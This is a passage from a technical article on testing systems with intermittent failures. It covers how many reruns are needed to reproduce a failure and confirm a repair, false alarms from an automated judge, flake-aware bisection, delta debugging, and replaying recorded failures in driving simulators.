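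Weighting doesn't work for rules that choose runs without any randomness, such as always running the scenario with the highest likelihood ratio or rerunning whatever a classifier selects. Scenarios that the rule would never choose have a selection probability of zero, so weighting the completed runs can't correct for their absence.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury recommend separate budgets for finding failures and for estimating reliability. In the running example with free preparation, a tester could set aside 200 of her 1,000 runs for randomly drawn scenarios, run once each. From those runs alone, she could estimate the average failure rate with a standard error of 0.021, no matter how she used the other 800.

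## Reruns after a failure has been seen

When a scenario fails, developers usually want more runs of it to reproduce the failure, find the cause and check that their repair worked. A tester who uses the whole budget to find failures will have none left for these runs.

### Reproducing a failure and checking a repair

The chance that n independent runs all pass, (1 − p)^n, is at most 5% when

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

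which gives 59 runs for p = 0.05 and 299 for p = 0.01. Before a repair, that many runs give the tester a 95% chance of reproducing the failure. After a repair, she should ask for the same number of clean runs, because a useless repair would then pass the check at most 5% of the time.

A few passes after a repair are weak evidence that it worked. If p = 0.05 and the repair did nothing, five runs in a row will still pass 77% of the time. A tester who gave the repair an even chance of working should raise that to only 56% after five passes, but to 95% after 59. *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests* describes several changes that Microsoft developers called fixes but that didn't make the tests fail less often. Failures can also be hard to reproduce. In three Microsoft projects, 637 tests known to be flaky were each rerun 500 times, and only 119 of them both passed and failed during those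 reruns.

The tester rarely knows p. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) calculates the number of reruns for each test from its observed pass and failure rates, which works well if those rates come from many runs. With few runs, p may be much lower than the observed failure rate, in which case a long series of passes is quite likely even without a repair. The table therefore averages (1 − p)^n over all possible values of p, assuming that failure probabilities are distributed as in the running example.

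| Results before the repair | Expected p | Clean runs needed if p is exactly that | Clean runs needed if p is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, which failed | 0.40 | 6 | 22 |
| One failure in 20 runs | 0.055 | 54 | 233 |
| Ten failures in 200 runs | 0.050 | 58 | 68 |

After one failure in 20 runs, the tester needs four times as many clean runs after the repair as the simple formula gives. Another 180 runs to measure the failure rate p would reduce that number by about 165, so they would add only about 15 runs in total. She has to do them on the old version, before anyone changes the code.

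A second failure doesn't prove that a scenario always fails. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 35,634 builds (automated attempts to compile and test a version of a program) whose outcome changed when developers reran them. In 10,406 of them (29%), the first rerun gave the same outcome as the original build. Some took 20 reruns to change.

### How much to hold back

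In the running example, 1,000 single runs find 100 failing scenarios but leave no runs for reproducing them. If the tester instead reruns each failing scenario until it fails again, up to a limit of 22 reruns, she needs an average of 4.3 reruns per failing scenario. With the same 1,000 runs, she can try 700 scenarios, find about 70 that fail, and use the other 300 runs to reproduce 67 of them.

Checking repairs takes more runs. A scenario that has failed twice needs about 14 clean runs on average. This is fewer than the 22 needed after a single failure, because the second failure makes a very low p less likely. If every failing scenario needs its own repair, and each repair works the first time, the budget covers only about 360 new scenarios and 36 failing ones. Often one repair fixes many scenarios because they share a fault. The tester can then save runs by checking the repair mainly on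 the scenario that failed most often.

She can spend the reserve unevenly over time. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) recommends a few reruns after each code change, more each night, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness.

### When the verdict is wrong

Some reported failures are mistakes by the test oracle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a language model judge wrongly flags 2% of sound runs and never misses a real failure, and that 0.1% of runs really fail. If a tester runs 10,000 scenarios once each, the judge will flag about 210 runs, but only about ten of those will be real failures.

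She can have the judge regrade the same transcripts, or rerun the flagged scenarios and grade the new transcripts. The table shows how many of the original 210 flags each check would confirm.

| Second check | Real failures confirmed | False alarms confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade; the judge's mistakes are random | 10 | 4 |
| Regrade; the judge misreads a transcript the same way each time | 10 | 200 |
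| Rerun; one scenario in 1,000 always fails | 10 | 4 |
| Rerun; every scenario fails once in 1,000 runs | 0.2 | 4 |

Regrading helps her find out whether the recorded run contained a failure, while rerunning helps her find out whether the scenario fails often. If every scenario fails once in 1,000 runs, a real failure will almost certainly not recur in one rerun, so she shouldn't dismiss it because the rerun passed. She should regrade first. If the judge may repeat its mistakes, she should have a different judge or a person read the 210 transcripts.

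False alarms also make repairs harder to check. Even after a perfect repair, this judge, with its 2% false alarm rate, would pass 59 runs in a row only 30% of the time. The tester therefore has to examine any flagged run before she rejects the repair. She also can't easily estimate the real failure rate by subtracting the false alarms. If she believes the false alarm rate is 1.9% when it is really 2%, her estimate will be about twice the true rate.

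Errors in a simulator need a different check from regrading. In one of the driving simulations that Amini and colleagues watched, the streets vanished. A judge could have correctly reported that the car left the road, and regrading would only have confirmed the report. Someone had to watch the simulation to see that it had broken down.

In ordinary software, testers can also compare a new failure with old ones without using any runs. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) found that flaky tests often fail repeatedly with the same error messages and stack traces (the lists of function calls that led to the failure). In the Apache Ambari project, 47 of 51 flaky tests consistently failed together with the same messages. A match suggests that the new failure has the same cause as an old one, but that cause may still be a fault in the program.

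### Finding the change that caused a failure

If a scenario used to pass and now fails, developers can use bisection to find the change responsible. They test the version halfway between a version that passed and a later one that failed, keep the half that must contain the change, and repeat. Ten steps are enough for about 1,000 versions.

An intermittent failure makes bisection much slower. If a faulty version fails with probability p = 0.05 on each run, it passes 59 runs in a row about 5% of the time. If all ten versions tested are faulty, developers need up to 103 runs per version for a 95% chance of judging every one correctly. *bayesian bisection* (2024) describes how one unlucky series of passes sends the search to the wrong half and how the developer, after noticing, has to doubt every version that seemed good.

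The remedy is to keep a probability for each possible culprit instead of discarding half of them at each step, so that earlier results remain useful even when one of them was misleading. Suppose versions 1 to 4 are equally likely to have introduced the fault. If version 2 passes one run, the odds that the culprit is version 1 or 2 fall by only 5%, because a faulty version passes 95% of the time. If only this fault can make version 2 fail, a failure rules out versions 3 and 4.

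Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, apply this idea at Google to the opposite problem. They assume that a test can fail by chance on a good version but never passes on a bad one. A pass at version 2 therefore clears versions 1 and 2, while a failure there only makes versions 3 and 4 less likely to be the culprit. Their method also allows for the original failure being a false alarm, with no change to blame. They report that when every version gets the same number of reruns, raising that number stops improving accuracy after a point.

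V8's *Flake bisect*, a tool for the developers of Google's JavaScript engine, first tries to determine how many repetitions it needs. It stops if it can't reach enough confidence, which typically happens with one-in-a-million failures and those that appear only when other tests run at the same time.

### Shrinking a failing scenario

A failing scenario may contain thousands of events, most of them irrelevant to the failure. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt introduced, automatically reruns the scenario with some events removed and keeps the smaller version if it still fails. Suppose a scenario has 16 events and event 11 alone causes the failure. The algorithm runs events 1–8, which pass, and events 9–16, which fail, so it keeps the second half. It then narrows the scenario to events 9–12, to 11–12 and finally to event 11.

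If events 3 and 11 are both necessary, neither half fails. The algorithm then divides the scenario into quarters and tries leaving out one quarter at a time. It stops when removing any single remaining event would make the failure disappear.

Each decision depends on the one before. If a scenario containing event 11 fails only 70% of the time and each halving is tested with a single run, the probability that all four halvings show the failure is 0.7⁴, or 24%. A misleading pass makes the algorithm keep irrelevant events, and an unrelated failure can make it discard an event needed to reproduce the original failure.

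*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts the method to software that controls physical machines. It shortens a scenario by starting it later, closer to the failure. The basic form runs every shortened candidate 30 times. It groups failures by their characteristics, so that a different failure doesn't count as a reproduction, and uses statistical tests to check that the candidate fails in a similar way to the original, and about as often or more often.

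Their faster form runs each candidate once:

1. If the candidate fails in a similar way to the original, the algorithm accepts it for now and shortens it further.
2. If it doesn't, the algorithm runs it another 30 times.
3. If those runs don't reproduce the failure reliably, the algorithm goes back through the earlier candidates until it finds one that does, running any unverified candidate 30 times.
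4. Before finishing, it verifies the shortest candidate with 30 runs if it hasn't already done so.

Suppose ten candidates each reproduce the failure 90% of the time. The basic form uses 300 runs. The faster form uses 10 single runs, about 30 more to check the one candidate that passes, and up to 30 for the final check, or about 70 in total. The faster form saves fewer runs if it often has to go back.

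The researchers tested both forms on a program that assigns elevators to passengers and on a small robot that followed three simulated racing circuits. The elevator scenarios covered six full days with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. Simulating a full day took up to 369 seconds, so 30 runs could take about three hours.

The faster form had a lower median running time in all nine scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. It shortened five of the scenarios significantly more than the basic form did, and reproduced the failure significantly more often in one. These comparisons don't show how much harm a single misleading pass does, because even the basic form runs every candidate more than once.

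A third form looks for moments when all the elevators are standing still and tries starting the scenario then. It wasn't significantly faster in any scenario, and in one elevator scenario it took about 43 minutes longer on average.

Valle and colleagues also found that the shortened scenarios reproduced their failures more often than the originals. They suggest that random variation has more opportunities in a long run to change what happens before the critical moment. Part of the increase may also come from the method, which rejects candidates that fail noticeably less often than the original.

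Repairs are easier to check when the failure occurs more reliably. If shortening a scenario raises the failure probability p from 0.3 to 0.9, the number of clean runs needed falls from nine to two, and each run is shorter. Developers should still run the original scenario after the repair, since it may also fail for a reason that the shortening removed.

### Replaying a recorded failure

If a tester can record what made a run fail, she may not need to wait for the failure to recur. In a fully controlled simulator such as FoundationDB's, recording the seed is enough to reproduce the failure. Most driving simulators aren't fully controlled, but parts of the driving system may still be deterministic.

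*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the planning module in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, always chooses the same path when given the same messages. These messages describe the car's position, traffic lights and the expected movements of other road users. However, the module may receive different messages, or process them at different times, from one simulation to the next.

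DeFT records the messages during an ordinary simulation. For each path the module planned, it estimates when the module read its inputs and selects the messages most likely to have been available then. It reruns the module on those messages without the simulator and compares the new path with the recorded one. This method reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 planned paths exactly, whereas rerunning the whole simulation reproduced 1,116 on average.

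Eight scenario generators produced 6,158 scenarios, of which 658 ended in a collision. Each of the 658 was rerun nine times. Between 86% and 91% of the collisions recurred in each round, and 471 recurred in all nine. DeFT reproduced the faulty planned path for all 658 every time.

Reproducing a failure with DeFT took 15 to 79 seconds on average, depending on the generator, compared with 57 to 334 seconds for full simulations, a time saving of 44% to 78%. These figures appear to leave out the time DeFT needs to reconstruct the inputs. Adding the paper's average reconstruction times, which are available for seven generators, reduces the saving for those generators to roughly 19% to 71%. However, DeFT has to reconstruct the inputs only once, no matter how many times developers replay them.

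Recording a run can change it. When Huai and colleagues had the planning module save its own inputs, it took about 23% longer to respond, enough to affect a system that depends on timing. DeFT avoids this delay by recording the messages that the modules already exchange.

DeFT reproduces the decision that led to the collision, but not the collision itself. It doesn't run the modules that detect obstacles or steer the car, so it can't reproduce faults in them. It also can't show how often the scenario fails, because every replay gives the same result.

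A replay can't fully check a repair either. The recorded messages reflect the old module's decisions, so if the repaired module steers the car elsewhere, the later messages will no longer match the car's position. DeFT counts the fault as gone if the module no longer plans the recorded faulty path, but the new path could be dangerous in a different way.

Developers therefore still need new simulations after a replay passes. In one of the paper's examples, the car cut in front of a vehicle waiting at a red light and hit it in four of 20 simulations. If the collision probability p were exactly 0.2, 14 simulations without a collision would be enough to check a repair. Allowing for uncertainty about p, using the spread from the running example, raises this to 21.
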